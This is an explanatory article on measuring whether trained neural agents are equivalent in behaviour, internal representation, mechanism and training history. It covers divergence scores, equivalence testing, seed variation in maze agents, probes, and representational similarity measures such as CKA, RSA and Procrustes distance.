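# Measuring whether trained agents that act alike also encode, compute and learn alike

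## Four ways in which two trained agents can be the same

In machine learning, an agent is a trained system that receives observations and responds with choices or predictions, often over many steps. Two agents can be the same in four ways. They can make the same choices, carry the same information in their internal activity, work out their choices by the same steps, or come out of the same training. The distinctions matter whenever someone studies one agent to learn about another. For example, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, explain that working out how a large network computes takes too many resources, so researchers would like to analyse a small network and apply the explanation to the large one. That works only if the two networks compute in the same way, which equal test scores do not establish.

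Some authors define "agent" more narrowly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. Many of the best-controlled comparisons come from small networks that only predict or classify, and these are agents only in the wider sense.

### The parts of a trained agent

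An agent's policy is the rule that leads from what it has observed so far to its next choice, or to a probability for each possible choice. In a neural network the policy depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves alone. When the network runs, inputs and weights together produce internal activity. A recurrent network takes in one observation at a time, and part of its activity carries over from each step to the next. This part is the hidden state, a vector of numbers. With weights *w*, input *x*ₜ and previous state *s*ₜ₋₁, the network computes an output and a new state:

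*y*ₜ = *f*_w(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₋₁)  and  *s*ₜ = *g*_w(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₋₁)

Once the weights and the starting state are fixed, these two functions settle the response to every possible sequence of inputs.

Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the error on the training data. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run.

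### Four agents that predict a coin

Suppose an agent watches tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and, after each toss, gives the probability that the next one will be heads. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the best prediction is Laplace's rule, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). It gives 3/5 after both heads-tails-heads (HTH) and THH, because only the counts matter. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) uses these two sequences to explain how a recurrent network can predict optimally and still have more internal states than it needs.

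Four imaginary agents all follow the rule. Agent A stores the number of heads and the number of tosses. Agent B stores the whole sequence and counts when it has to predict. Agent C stores the two counts twice and reads only the second copy. Agent D has exactly the same final weights as A but was trained on the same sequences in a different order. This can happen if each training step sums the corrections over the whole data set, because order doesn't change the sum. If training updates the weights after each example, a different order nearly always produces different weights.

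| Agent | State after HTH | State after THH | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | 3/5 |
| B | HTH | THH | 3/5 |
| C | (2, 3, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 2, 3) | 3/5 |
| D | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | 3/5 |

### The four definitions

Two agents are *behaviourally equivalent* if they make the same choices on a stated set of inputs, within a stated tolerance. The four coin agents make the same choices on every sequence, with a tolerance of zero. The definition has to include the set of inputs because an agent that remembered only the latest twenty tosses would agree with A on every sequence of up to twenty tosses, then disagree at the twenty-first. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, their survey of measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) likewise note that high agreement between classifiers may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that inputs unlike the training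 data tend to bring out differences.

Two agents are *representationally equivalent* if their internal activity carries the same information or has the same geometry, up to a stated class of transformations. The definition needs such a class because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so two networks shouldn't count as different just because neuron 5 in one has the same role as neuron 9 in the other. Klabunde and colleagues formalize this with two matrices, *R* and *R*′, which record the two networks' activity on the same inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The representations are equivalent with respect to a chosen group of transformations if some transformation in that group turns *R* into *R*′. The group may contain only reorderings of the neurons, or also rotations and reflections, or every invertible linear map. A wider group counts more pairs as equivalent.

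Agents A and C are equivalent if rotation and scaling are allowed, but different if only reordering is. The distance between any two of C's states is √2 times the distance between the corresponding states of A, and once A's states are padded with two zeros, a rotation followed by a rescaling turns them into C's. Agents A and B differ under all of these groups, because HTH and THH give identical rows in A's matrix but distinct rows in B's, and no invertible map can turn identical rows into distinct ones. Klabunde and colleagues report the criticism that invertible linear maps allow too much, because once a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, all representations of full rank (those in which no input's activity is a weighted sum of the others') count as equivalent.

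*Mechanistic equivalence* requires two agents to compute their choices by the same causal steps. Researchers can test for this by examining the agents' weights or by intervening, which means deliberately changing a network's activity or weights to see how its output changes. Overwriting the 2 in Agent A's state with a 0 after HTH lowers its prediction from 3/5 to 1/5. In Agent C, the same change to the first copy leaves the prediction at 3/5, while changing the second copy lowers it to 1/5.

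Whether A and C are mechanistically equivalent depends on the level of description. "Count, then divide" describes both, but a diagram of their parts shows two idle numbers in C that A lacks. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation of a network (an account of the algorithm it runs) relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and they call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They argue that a notion of equivalence without such a level leads to pathological results.

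Agent B differs more from A, because it keeps a record and counts at the end. Sun and Toneva built differences of this size on purpose. They hand-coded six transformers, the type of network behind current language models, each with a different method for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sort the list and check the result, and the other two count to catch duplicates. From each method they generated 100 networks that differ in architecture and weights but keep the method, and all 600 reached at least 96% accuracy. Accuracy alone would not have shown which networks sort and which count. Similar accuracy is still a weaker match than identical choices, since two networks can make their few errors on different lists.

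Two agents are *developmentally equivalent* if they reached their final state by the same training history, at a stated level of detail. At the strictest level, they had identical weights after every training step and saw the same data in the same order. A looser version might require only that they acquired the same abilities in the same sequence. Agents A and D fail the strict test because they saw the data in different orders. Their final weights are identical, so detecting this requires a log of the data order for each agent. Checkpoints can distinguish two histories only where the runs passed through different weights, and A and D had the same weights throughout if they started from the same weights and every step summed over the whole data set.

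### What implies what

Under the strict definitions, the implications run in only one direction. Repeating a training run exactly, with the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and the same arithmetic, produces the same final weights. (Reusing the seed may not be enough, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.) Two agents with the same weights, given the same starting state and inputs, have the same activity at every step, make the same choices and respond in the same way to any given intervention.

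None of these implications holds in reverse. Agent D has the same weights as A but a different history, and Agent B makes the same choices as A with different activity. Identical activity doesn't imply identical weights either. A twin of Agent C that read the first copy of the counts would pass through exactly the same hidden states as C and give the same predictions, but its output weights would differ, and intervening on the first copy would change its answer but not C's.

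Two agents with the same hidden state can still make different choices, because different output weights could turn (2, 3) into a different number. According to Klabunde and colleagues, it is safe to infer that if two networks clearly differ in their outputs, their representations differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference.

Researchers seldom have exact matches, and with looser ones the forward implications can fail too. The most common looser match is "same recipe, new seed", where architecture, data and procedure stay the same and the random choices change. The weights then differ, and the other kinds of sameness aren't guaranteed. A recipe that scores only the predictions gives A and B the same score, so one seed could end near A and another near B. The score also doesn't constrain behaviour on sequences longer than any in training, so even the agents'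 choices may differ there. These differences are possible but not predicted for every task. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different starting weights and saw them converge on nearly the same behaviour.

"Same decodable information" is another substitute. A probe is a small model trained to read a variable from another network's activity. A probe could recover the number of heads from A, from B, and from either copy in C, but it would succeed just as well on an agent that stored the counts and always answered 1/2. With B, the probe itself would do the adding. Van Duijn and colleagues warn more generally that a powerful enough probe may learn the task instead of reading the answer out of the network, and that a network may not use information that a probe can decode. They therefore treat interventions as the strongest evidence, and note that such evidence is scarce,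 partly because it requires access to the weights.

Loose descriptions of mechanisms have the same weakness. An agent that uses Laplace's rule and one that predicts (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1) both count and then divide, but after HTH the first predicts 0.6 and the second 0.625.

### Equivalence and similarity

An equivalence relation has three properties. Everything is equivalent to itself; if X is equivalent to Y, then Y is equivalent to X; and if X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z, then X is equivalent to Z. The last property, transitivity, makes it possible to sort agents into classes that do not overlap. Klabunde and colleagues' definition has all three properties because its transformations form a group. A group contains the transformation that changes nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn.

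Trained networks almost never match exactly, so researchers compute a similarity score and decide how close two networks must be to count as a match. Matching within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose that after HTH three agents put the chance of heads at 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68, and that a gap of up to 0.05 counts as a match. The first agent matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third are 0.08 apart. A chain of eleven agents spaced 0.04 apart would run from 0.60 to 1.00, with each agent matching the next.

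If the score is a metric, meaning a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the drift is limited, because two steps of at most 0.05 cannot add up to more than 0.10. Several popular scores for representations do not guarantee such a limit as they stand. In Klabunde and colleagues' overview, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, is a metric. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how similarly two networks treat each pair of inputs, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how alike two geometries are from 0 to 1, are not metrics. Some scores are not even symmetric, such as one that measures how well a linear map predicts one network's activity from the other's. The direction matters for the coin agents because B's stored sequence determines A's counts,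 but not the reverse.

This matters for the plan to explain large networks by studying small ones. Even if a small network is close enough to a medium one, and the medium one to a large one, the explanation of the small network may still fail for the large one, so researchers have to compare the small and large networks directly.

The tolerance depends on what the comparison is for. For a bettor who backs the more likely side, predictions of 0.60 and 0.64 lead to the same bet, but predictions of 0.48 and 0.52 lead to opposite bets.

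### Marr and Pylyshyn

Cognitive scientists drew similar distinctions decades ago. David Marr, who studied vision, separated the computational level (what problem a system solves), the algorithmic level (how it solves it) and the implementational level (how the solution is physically realised). The terms "weak" and "strong" equivalence were in print by 1974, in Rosenberg and Mackintosh's *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation*. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) place weak equivalence at Marr's computational level and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence at the algorithmic level. They consider Pylyshyn's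 standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers, so they rename it "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a match on seven features of the problem-solving process, such as trial and revision. Later papers may use "strong equivalence" in either sense.

Behavioural and mechanistic equivalence are close to Pylyshyn's weak and strong equivalence, respectively. Marr's levels fit less closely. Van Duijn and colleagues call them similar, but not identical, to their own division into behaviour, representation and mechanism. Neither Marr's scheme nor Pylyshyn's covers training history. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The levels still help to settle some disputes. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), much of the confusion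 over whether separately trained networks find the same solution comes from comparing them without specifying the level.

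## Measuring whether two agents make the same choices

Behavioural equivalence is the only kind of sameness that researchers can test without access to an agent's weights, activity or training log. They still have to decide how to score the difference between two agents' choices, which situations to test, and how much testing is enough.

### Agreement, divergence and return

The simplest score is action agreement, which is how often two agents choose the same action when put in the same state. A state is a situation in the environment, such as a position in a maze. For an agent with memory, it also includes everything the agent has observed and done so far.

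Agreement works well when each agent always chooses the same action in a given state. Many agents instead sample actions from learned probabilities, so agreement between their sampled actions understates how closely they match. For example, if an agent goes left with probability 0.6 and right otherwise, two copies of it go the same way only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Comparing each agent's most likely action removes this noise but ignores how strongly each agent favours that action.

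A divergence compares all the probabilities. If *P*(*a*) and *Q*(*a*) are the probabilities that two agents give to action *a* in some state, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σₐ *P*(*a*) ln[*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)]

It is zero only when the two distributions match. It depends on which agent comes first, and it is infinite if *Q* rules out an action that *P* sometimes takes. Researchers often combine the two directions into a symmetric KL. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both agents with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

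JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. Its square root is a metric, so the distance between agents A and C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The table gives the scores for three pairs of agents at a fork in a maze.

| Chance of going left (*P*, *Q*) | Same likeliest action? | KL(*P*‖*Q*) | KL(*Q*‖*P*) | JS |
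|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60 | Yes | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.063 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | No | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 1.00, 0.00 | No | infinite | infinite | 0.693 |

Agreement between most likely actions is zero for the agents in the second row, even though they are almost identical, and perfect for the agents in the first row, which differ much more.

To compare agents over a whole task, researchers average the divergence over many states. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent to earn more reward. They ran two algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. Both algorithms earned high rewards, but the symmetric KL between runs was very large. In a task that rewards a simulated cheetah for running, three trained agents started from the same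 position. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

A low divergence can mislead too, because randomness lowers it. Two agents that act uniformly at random have a divergence of zero, whatever either has learned. Hussing and colleagues prove a related bound for agents that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/α), where *Q*(*a*) here is the agent's estimate of the action's value and α, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. If two agents' estimates differ by at most Δ, their KL divergence is at most 2Δ/α. Doubling the temperature halves the bound without bringing the estimates any closer. Hussing and colleagues used extra randomness during training to cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold. Because randomness alone could have caused that drop, they also measured the distance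 between the agents' actions, which fell as well, showing that the agents had become more alike.

The third measure is return, the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for less. Regret is the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return. These are the right measures when several actions are equally good and the question is whether one agent can replace another without losing reward. Suppose the goal in an empty grid is three squares to the right of the start and two up. One agent goes right first and the other goes up first, and both need five steps. The rectangle with the start and goal at opposite corners has 11 squares besides the goal. The agents choose different actions on six of them, but these differences don't lower either agent's return.

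Two agents can earn the same return while making different choices. For example, one may take the upper route to a goal and the other the lower route. If someone then digs a pit on the upper route, only the first agent falls in. Mean return can also hide differences in the returns themselves, since an agent that always earns 10 has the same mean as one that earns 0 half the time and 20 otherwise. A compromise between comparing returns and comparing actions is to weight each disagreement by the difference in value between the two chosen actions, but this requires the true values, which researchers can compute only for small tasks.

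In long tasks, even a full list of choices may not reveal an agent's strategy. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, argue that reward was an adequate summary for games like Pong, which have only one way to score well. They trained recurrent networks to survive in a 96 × 96 grid with predators and patches of food that run out and slowly refill. By splitting paths of tens of thousands of steps into segments, they found that the agents first explored in loops from their starting point and later travelled mostly between known patches. A statistical model of return visits showed that agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches that had yielded more food. In some runs, though not in all, agents also preferred patches where their own estimate of their position was less certain. The study wasn't designed to test equivalence, but its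 measures could show that two agents with equal survival times forage differently. However, Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that behaviour alone seldom shows whether an agent walking towards food has planned its route or is following a simple rule.

### Whose states to test

If each agent acts on its own, the two see different states after their first disagreement, and the researcher can no longer compare them choice by choice. The researcher can instead let the first agent act and record what the second would have done at every step, given the same history. This tests only the states that the first agent visits. The KL divergence between whole episodes also leaves out states that only the second agent reaches, because it equals the sum of the per-step divergences averaged over the first agent's episodes.

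Hussing and colleagues average over the states that all runs of an algorithm visit, weighted by how often the runs visit them. This treats the runs evenly, but as they note, two algorithms may be tested on different states, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Using a fixed set of states solves that problem, but the set may include many states that no agent would ever visit.

Whether states the agents never encounter matter depends on the definition of equivalence. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines it formally for deterministic agents. A history is a sequence of observations, rewards and actions. It is *possible* for an agent if the agent would have chosen each action in it at that point. Two agents are equivalent if they choose the same action after every history that is possible for the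 first.

The definition gives the same result whichever agent comes first. Suppose two agents satisfy it but differ after some history possible for the second agent, and take the shortest such history. They agreed at every earlier point, so the first agent would have taken the same actions, and the history is possible for it too. By the definition, the agents must then agree after it, which is a contradiction.

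Two agents can satisfy this definition and still be different functions. Alexander and colleagues describe one agent that always takes action *a*, and another that does the same except after one particular history in which it has just taken action *b*. Neither agent ever takes *b* first, so neither can produce that history. An ordinary environment cannot distinguish them, because it responds only to what an agent actually does. Alexander and colleagues also describe an environment that can distinguish them by simulating the agent. It gives an initial reward of 1 or 0, depending on what the agent would do after that history.

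More ordinary events can also put an agent in a state it would never have reached on its own. For example, a human may drive for a while and hand back control, or a robot may slip. If such events are likely, the test needs to include states from outside both agents' own trajectories. If an agent gives every action a nonzero probability, it can produce any sequence of actions, so the exemption for impossible histories no longer applies.

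### How much testing is enough

Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 states independently at random, and two agents make the same choice in all of them. If the agents' true disagreement rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no disagreements is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so at 95% confidence the agents could still disagree in up to about 0.3% of states. Dividing 3 by the number of states tested approximates this upper limit.

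Small disagreement rates add up over an episode. If the agents disagree at 1% of steps, independently from step to step, the chance of at least one disagreement in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.3% per step, it is 26%. To be 95% confident that no more than 1% of 100-step episodes contain a disagreement, a researcher would need to test about 30,000 independent states and find no disagreements.

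However, successive states in an episode are rarely independent. Two agents may agree everywhere except in one room, so that an episode has either no disagreements or a dozen. Counting episodes instead of steps is safer. If ten independent episodes contain no disagreement, up to 26% of all episodes could still contain one. Counting 1,000 independent steps gives the same figure, but the episode count is valid however disagreements cluster within an episode. The first disagreement also does not show much about how badly the outcome is affected. In the empty grid, the two agents take different paths from the first step and still reach the same goal, whereas in other tasks a wrong turn may end the episode.

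Sampling always leaves some doubt about whether two agents make the same choices. Finite testing can remove that doubt if both agents are deterministic, start from a known state, have a finite set of possible observations and have a known, finite number of internal states. By a classical result from automata theory, if one agent has *m* internal states and the other has *n*, and they ever choose differently, they do so on some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 1 observations.

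The proof pools the *m* + *n* internal states and groups those that give the same action for any one observation. If this gives one group, the agents always act alike. Otherwise there are at least two groups, and longer sequences of observations can only split them further. Once lengthening the sequences by one observation splits no group, lengthening them again won't either. Since *m* + *n* states can form at most *m* + *n* groups, the splitting must end by length *m* + *n* − 1. Some pairs of agents can't be told apart with anything shorter. For example, an agent that always goes left needs one internal state, and an agent that goes left nine times and then right needs ten. They first differ at step ten, which is 1 + 10 − 1.

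With two possible observations and ten internal states per agent, a complete test consists of all 2¹⁹ (524,288) observation sequences of length 19. A researcher who can read the internal states needs at most 200 checks, two for each of the 100 possible pairs of states. The bound is usually useless for recurrent networks, because a hidden state of 64 32-bit numbers can take up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ values. The coin agent that stores its counts has no finite bound, since the counts can grow without limit.

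Small tasks allow exhaustive checks. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate one expert taxi driver in a small simulated world. Each network chose its actions from the current state alone. A program then followed each network through every state the network could reach while trying to complete five jobs. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed all five jobs.

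Gross and colleagues then tested five of these identical networks on longer versions of the task. With six jobs, the networks' chances of completing every job ranged from 0.5 to 1. With seven, two networks always failed and one always succeeded. With nine, all five always failed, although the expert still succeeded every time. The result of the exhaustive check held only for the states that the five-job task could produce.

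### Why finding no difference is not enough

Many researchers compare average returns with an ordinary significance test. They assume the true averages are equal and check whether the data contradict this. "No significant difference" may mean the agents are alike, or that the data are too noisy or too few to show a difference. On one task with a simulated one-legged hopper, Hussing and colleagues report that published mean returns range from 250 to 500, with confidence intervals often half as large as the mean. Comparing a few runs on this task could easily miss a large gap.

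Equivalence testing presumes that two agents differ meaningfully until the data show otherwise. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a margin δ, the largest difference that would be unimportant for the purpose at hand. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, usually at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out a true difference of −δ or lower, and the other tests whether they rule out a difference of δ or higher. The researcher can call the agents equivalent within the margin only if the data rule out both. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

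Suppose the margin is 2 points of return and the observed difference is 1 point. With a standard error of 2, the 90% interval runs from about −2.3 to 4.3. The ordinary test shows no significant difference and the equivalence test does not establish sameness, so it is still unclear whether the agents are equivalent. With a standard error of 0.5, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8, which is within the margin. The agents therefore count as equivalent, even though the ordinary test also shows a significant difference. The two results are compatible because the difference is real but too small to matter.

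The margin has to be chosen before anyone sees the data, because someone who has seen the data can choose one wide enough to pass. A disagreement rate cannot fall below zero, so a single one-sided test is enough. Two agents that agree on all of 1,000 independent states pass with a margin of 0.5% and fail with a margin of 0.1%.

Thousands of test episodes can show precisely how two particular agents differ, but they show almost nothing about what the same training recipe would produce with another seed. To study the recipe, the researcher has to count each trained agent as one data point, however many episodes it is tested on.

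### Agents that differ only in their seed

Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went for the gem, as if they had learned the colour and not the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), the largest study of this kind on maze agents, found a flaw in that test. Once the image was shrunk for the agent, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

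In each of the main experiments, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, recording which object it reached first and how many steps it took, to separate a changed preference from lost skill. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, and a random one took 96. Agents stepped on even an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the goal, so reaching one object first in 80% of mazes counted as a full preference.

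Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. All were trained the same way, and most remained skilled. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this variation to the way screens encode yellow, as red plus green. An agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. In agents trained on a black background, the preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between a yellow gem and a red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. The colour channels also don't fully explain why agents trained to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel, still split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

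Rare behaviour was even harder to find. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained ten agents would almost certainly have missed this behaviour.

More recent maze experiments cannot show how much the seed matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects. They found that shape tended to guide choices more than colour did, and that preferences from a first round of training persisted after a second. But Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so a surprising preference in any one agent could reflect its training goals or chance.

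Better evidence on seeds comes from small classifiers, which are not agents in the full sense. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to judge strings of parentheses. In the training data, checking that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal gave the same answers as checking that they nested properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they fell into distinct groups when tested on strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, such as ")(". Some counted, some required proper nesting, and a few judged by the first symbol alone, a shortcut they did not rely on for familiar strings. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the seed.

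An average over seeds can hide a split between runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when networks had to add numbers longer than those in training, some runs succeeded and others failed, so the mean accuracy described neither group well.

Scores on standard tests can be much steadier between training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of language models and found that accuracy was generally consistent between seeds of the same model size. The only two outliers were runs of a model with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden jumps in training error. These results cover overall scores rather than individual answers, and even classifiers matched on accuracy can disagree on about 3% of inputs.

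## Measuring whether two agents encode the same information

"Encoding the same information" can mean that a researcher can read the same variables from both agents' activity. More strictly, it can mean that the activity also has the same geometry, so that situations close together in one agent's activity are close together in the other's. Agent A, the coin predictor, stores the number of heads and the number of tosses. Suppose a copy stores ten times the number of heads, along with the number of tosses. A researcher could still recover both counts from the copy, but the distances between states would change. In Agent A, the state (2, 3) is closer to (3, 3) than to (2, 5), whereas the copy stores that state as (20, 3), which is closer to (20, 5) than to (30, 3).

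Both comparisons need the two agents' hidden states on the same inputs, so the researcher feeds both agents the same recorded episodes and saves their hidden states at the same steps.

### Reading a variable with a probe

Suppose two agents search a maze, and a researcher wants to know whether both keep track of which side the goal is on. The researcher saves each agent's hidden state at every step of the recorded episodes, along with the correct side (left or right), then assigns each whole episode to either a training set or a test set. Hidden states at neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so splitting an episode between the sets would put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

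The researcher then trains a separate probe for each agent, using the same type of probe and the same training episodes. One probe can't serve both agents, because each agent's neurons are numbered arbitrarily. In the test episodes, the researcher measures how well each probe predicts which side the goal is on. Equal scores don't show that the agents encode the same information, because the probes may be wrong in different states. If each is right in 90% of test states, both may be right in only 80%, so it is worth comparing their errors state by state.

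Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a definition that makes clear what a probe measures. Let *V* be the family of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. *H*_V(*Y*|*Z*) is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family can reach when it predicts the variable *Y* from the activity *Z*. *H*_V(*Y*|∅) is the lowest loss without access to the activity. The usable information is the difference:

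*I*_V(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*|∅) − *H*_V(*Y*|*Z*)

The result depends on the family of probes. Suppose one agent's state holds the last two tosses of a fair coin, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and another agent's state holds only the product of those two numbers. The variable is whether the two tosses matched. The product is +1 if they matched and −1 if they didn't, so a linear probe can read the variable perfectly from the second agent, which gives one bit of usable information. A linear probe on the first agent can do no better than predict 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. A probe that can multiply its inputs gets the full bit from either agent. Researchers therefore have to specify the family of probes before they can say whether the two agents carry the same variable.

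### Controls for probes

Suppose the probes identify which side the goal is on with 92% accuracy in one maze agent and 90% in the other. Training may have had little to do with this similarity, because a recurrent network with random weights still mixes recent observations into its hidden state, and a probe can often recover them. The control is to feed the same episodes to an untrained network with the same architecture and train a probe on its activity. If that probe reaches 88%, training added only four percentage points of accuracy in the first agent and two in the second.

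Shuffling the labels checks for a different problem, information leaking from the training set to the test set. The researcher keeps the hidden states, reassigns the labels at random between episodes and retrains the probe. Accuracy on the test set should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has leaked. This can happen when the goal stays on one side for a whole episode and the researcher splits the data by step, so that steps from the same episode end up in both sets. The probe can then identify the episode and output its label, even if the label is random. Accuracy on the training set shows how much the probe can memorise. With 1,000 neurons and 500 training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels.

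The probe's size matters because a large probe can compute a variable that the agent doesn't. If a probe of the same size reaches 92% from the raw observations, a score of 92% from the hidden state doesn't show that the agent has computed the variable. Researchers can start with linear probes and gradually enlarge them, keeping the same limits for both agents. They can also vary the amount of training data. If a probe needs 100 labelled states for one agent and 10,000 for the other, both agents encode the variable, but it is much harder to decode from the second.

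Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the agent uses a variable. It also tests only the variables that someone thought of, so two agents that match on ten variables may differ on an eleventh.

### Four scores for geometry

Geometry scores compare the two activity matrices *R* and *R*′ directly, without a list of variables. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean first. In the formulas below, ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*, and *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns swapped.

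Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of rows in *R*, does the same for *R*′, and correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA(*R*, *R*′) = corr(distances in *R*, distances in *R*′)

With *N* inputs, each list has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries. Researchers often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes.

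Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each neuron in one network varies with each neuron in the other, and divides by the same quantity within each network:

CKA(*R*, *R*′) = ‖*R*ᵀ*R*′‖² / (‖*R*ᵀ*R*‖ ‖*R*′ᵀ*R*′‖)

The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after the best rotation or reflection *Q*:

Procrustes(*R*, *R*′) = min over *Q* of ‖*RQ* − *R*′‖ = √(‖*R*‖² + ‖*R*′‖² − 2‖*R*ᵀ*R*′‖_*)

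Here ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and a distance of zero is a perfect match. If one network has fewer neurons, the researcher pads its matrix with columns of zeros. Linear predictivity allows any linear map *W* and gives the share of variance in *R*′ that the best map can predict from *R*:

LP(*R* → *R*′) = 1 − (min over *W* of ‖*R*′ − *RW*‖²) / ‖*R*′‖²

The score can differ between the two directions. The map also needs testing on new inputs, for the same reason as a probe.

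The table lists the changes to a network's activity that leave each score as it was.

| Score | Reordering neurons | Rotation or reflection | Scaling all activity equally | Adding the same vector to every row | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | Only if the researcher rescales both matrices first | Only if the researcher subtracts the means first | No |
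| Linear predictivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the network that does the predicting |

The entries for RSA depend on the choice of distance. The original version measures how strongly two rows correlate across neurons, and Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that its result can change when the activity rotates.

### Stretching four vectors

A small example shows how far the scores can differ. Suppose a network with two neurons responds to four inputs with the activity vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second network responds with the same vectors stretched tenfold along the first axis: (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

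Linear predictivity is 1 in both directions, because multiplying or dividing the first coordinate by ten turns either set into the other. For CKA, *R*ᵀ*R* has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, *R*′ᵀ*R*′ has 200 and 2, and *R*ᵀ*R*′ has 20 and 2, with zeros everywhere else. This gives

CKA = (20² + 2²) / (√(2² + 2²) × √(200² + 2²)) = 404/565.7 ≈ 0.71

Rotating the original vectors instead of stretching them leaves CKA at exactly 1. The table adds the other scores.

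| Score | After a 45° rotation | After the tenfold stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity, either direction | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance, with both matrices scaled to size 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and rank correlation | 1 | 0 |
| RSA with cosine distances and rank correlation | 1 | 1 |

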